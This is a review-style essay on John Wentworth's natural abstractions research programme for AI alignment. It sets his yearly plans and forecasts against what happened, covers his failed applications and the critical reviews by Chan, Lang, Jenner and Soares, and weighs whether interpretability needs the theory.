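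Most results appeared as posts on the forum LessWrong, often with a proof sketch instead of a full proof. Each post added a small piece, so newcomers struggled to see how the posts fitted together. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore included a reading guide, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, with their review. Commenters did much of the checking that journal referees normally do.

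### Forecasts and results

Wentworth has published a plan for AI alignment around the end of every year since 2021. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he hopes to understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable, then find a good target among an AI system's concepts, and then redirect the system's search towards it.

According to *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth at first gave his plan a better than even chance of working before AI killed everyone. He privately expected it to take eight years, about three for the core theory and five for putting it into practice. The table compares his forecasts with what happened.

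| Due | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Efficient algorithms for computing abstractions in simulated worlds | None by December 2022 |
| About the end of 2024 | Core theory finished | Still looking for the next main piece in December 2025 |
| End of 2026 | Alignment researchers agree on basic questions and tools | Wentworth had largely given up on this by December 2024 |
| End of 2029 | Theory works in practice | Two attempts at applications, neither successful by December 2024 |

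The second date is approximate because he expected theory and practice to overlap. In December 2022, he reported that theory was ahead of schedule and practice slightly behind. He noted that this combination can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality.

Wentworth and Lorell first tried to apply natural latents in an image editor. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), they spent three to four months trying to edit natural latents inside an image-generating network, hoping that the changes would feel natural to users. They took the quickest route at every step. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they consider the project a major mistake. They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, without a notable result.

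The failed editor also casts doubt on an earlier success. In 2022, Wentworth reported that computing "local" abstractions in an image network worked quite well. He later said that the two experiments worked about equally well, but he set a much higher standard for the second. The first experiment used a small network for handwritten digits and only had to move something in a natural way, while the editor was supposed to do things like move one person's head.

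By December 2024, Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell thought they needed to be three to four times as productive to be on track, though he also said they had achieved far more than he would have expected of two people in 2020.

A year later, Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) shifted the main focus from natural latents to finding the next piece of theory. Natural latents may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, but they give little information about how those variables are related. For a gas, the theory might identify energy, volume and the number of particles, but not the gas law that relates them. It also doesn't explain how best to represent the variables, or how to generate realistic small-scale detail from them.

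### Two critical reviews

In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised the programme's strategy as well as its mathematics. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and in April, September and December 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. Nearly two years after the project began, there had still been no major test.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also questioned how the theorems would help with alignment. Wentworth argued that researchers need a theory of abstraction before they can define an agent's values. They compared his argument to insisting on measure theory, the formal foundation of probability, before doing any probability. Measure theory helps, but a lot of useful probability can be done without it. Another hope was that a theory of good concepts would make it easier to define terms like "agency" and "optimiser". Chan, Lang and Jenner thought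 this unlikely, partly because such concepts seem more mathematical than physical ones like "tree".

The reviewers also complained that the programme made little use of existing research, such as studies of whether separate networks learn the same features. They objected, too, that Wentworth relied on others to tidy up his proofs. Nobody had written out a full proof of the telephone theorem until the reviewers did so, a year and a half after he published it. In the discussion, a commenter added that a claim about what all minds learn should draw on learning theory, which studies how much data and computation it takes to learn something.

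Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a harsher review later that month. He had once hoped to develop a similar theory. In that theory, concepts like "window" would be looser versions of the energy of a gas, which even a very intelligent observer has to use once collisions have scrambled the details.

Soares questioned Wentworth at length and concluded that Wentworth had oversold his technical results. One theorem about redundant information applied only to infinitely many variables. Soares objected that real collections of objects are finite, and he found a case in which the infinite result differed from the limit of the finite ones, so the theorem could not be relied on for finite systems.

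He also thought that the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumed the existence of a small summary, when the puzzle is why such summaries are so common. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he hadn't paid enough attention to it.

Soares's simplest example concerned Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market will pass up certain gains. In the example, a stranger offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then the same deal with the roles reversed. Alice would refuse the first and Bob the second, although accepting both would leave each $2 better off. Soares replied that two capable traders would accept both, or agree in advance to share the gains. Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation.

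Despite all this, Soares thought Wentworth's intuitions were good and was on balance enthusiastic about the research. His main concern was trust. When a researcher cites a theorem in support of a claim, readers assume the theorem supports it, and Soares had found that it often didn't.

### Replies and later work

Wentworth accepted several criticisms of the theory but defended his methods. He argued that academic incentives push researchers to make their results easy to defend, even when this slows the search for truth. He also argued that formalising an idea too early can mean proving things about the wrong definition. He ran experiments when he expected to learn from them, including some simple checks on small networks in 2022. One reviewer replied that more precision would help Wentworth reach true and useful results sooner.

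The failed proof of August 2025 supports the reviewer. Chan, Lang and Jenner had argued that a single counterexample can refute a precise claim, whereas a critic of a vague claim has to refute every possible reading of it. Harwood and Gillen refuted a precise claim with a counterexample. Soares had spent significant time on the earlier, looser claims without being able to pin down all his concerns.

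Later work has answered some of the criticisms. Natural latents come with explicit error bounds and apply to as few as two observables, which addresses the objection about infinite systems. The 2025 paper contains full proofs, and a computer has checked the proofs in the 2026 paper. The programme is also better connected to existing research, though partly because commenters pointed out the links.

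But Soares's question about why small summaries exist remains open, because the translation theorem doesn't explain when a natural latent will exist in the world. How to represent concepts is also unresolved, although Wentworth called it his main subject in 2023. The major experiments have still not appeared. One of the reviewers later stood by the criticisms and regretted not stressing that Wentworth's writing was much more optimistic than the reviewers' own view.

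### Whether interpretability needs the theory

Wentworth's main argument for prioritising this work is that many different alignment plans get stuck on the problem of abstraction. He thinks engineering usually goes well when a basic theory already narrows the search, but usually not when it relies on trial and error without one. In interpretability, a researcher who finds a pattern inside a network has to know what kind of thing in the world it could represent. He considers sparse features one such kind, but probably far from the only one.

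This is why he prefers to study networks that generate images. A link between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model doesn't show how the words relate to actual humans and dogs, while an image network has to build its pictures of humans and dogs out of simpler visual patterns. Critics replied that text corresponds more directly to human concepts, and that the general laws of learning are probably much the same for language and image networks.

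Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that interpretability researchers were already making progress on the hypothesis without the theory. They argued that people usually understand a network's inputs, so working out what the network does with them can show what its internal activity means. Wentworth answered that if this were enough, there would be nothing left to interpret, because a whole network is already a known computation on inputs that people understand. He said the method had worked for small circuits, such as those that detect edges, but quickly failed for larger ones. A reviewer agreed about this limit but was unsure how Wentworth's theory would help.

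Research on sparse autoencoders gives each side some support. Researchers found many recognisable features without a theory of abstraction. However, a good theory might settle which features are basic, though natural latents can't yet do so.

Other critics doubt that any simple theory could describe human concepts. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* accused Wentworth and Lorell of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and said that natural latents lump together importantly different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". Another commenter compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy. These objections are a good reason to doubt that natural latents are close to a complete theory of concepts, but they matter less for the translation theorem, which does not include that claim.

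### Neglect, speed and side effects

Supporters can also argue that each additional researcher could make a large difference because few people work on these foundations. Wentworth's view of this has changed. In 2022, he said that two other alignment theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had converged on roughly the same problem, which he took as a sign that the field was maturing. By 2024, he was planning to do more of the work with Lorell. One of the 2023 reviewers noticed that people were discussing natural abstractions much less, and suggested that many might have quietly become more pessimistic about them. Neglect alone is therefore a weak argument for the programme, because researchers may have looked at it and decided against it.

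The objection about speed is harder to answer. In December 2024, Wentworth said that if the excitement about OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 was justified, AI systems might be able to improve themselves in broad ways within two to three years. If it wasn't, which he thought more likely, there were probably about ten years left, and interest in AI would probably slump in the next year or so. That slump had not happened by October 2026. On the shorter timeline, AI systems might be able to improve themselves between late 2026 and late 2027, well before even his original eight-year estimate runs out.

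He answers that AI systems could do some of the research if time is short, but he expects human understanding to remain the main limit, because people have to distinguish real progress from plausible nonsense. The computer-checked proof of August 2026 fits this view, because language models helped settle the conjecture quickly but didn't leave people with an argument they could easily learn from.

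A successful theory could also speed up AI development. Wentworth takes the general risk seriously enough that in 2022 he declined to list the technical obstacles between existing networks and human-level AI, in case the list helped someone overcome them. He hoped that the theory would make today's fluid simulators obsolete, which shows how widely useful a good theory might be. For now, the risk is hypothetical because neither the fluid simulation nor the image editing application worked. A theory too weak for these uses is unlikely to do much for AI development or alignment.

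### What would count as progress

Wentworth would count it as progress if researchers found a general account of how trained networks represent the structure of their environment, especially one they could apply without already knowing that structure. They could then study networks to learn which abstractions the world contains. Soares wanted a theorem that works for finite systems and explains when small summaries exist. Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted experiments, and noted that no theorem shows that a broad class of learners acquires the same concepts. The commenter who criticised the jump to a general theory asked for concrete evidence that the theory would help people point AI systems at the right goals.

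A better version of the image editor could meet several of these demands at once. If its designers used the theory to choose which variables to edit, without relying on human labels, and users found the edits more natural than those of existing tools, that would be evidence that the theory can find human concepts inside a network. Pointing a system at a goal would require more, because a concept that works well for editing pictures could still fail when a powerful search optimizes for it.
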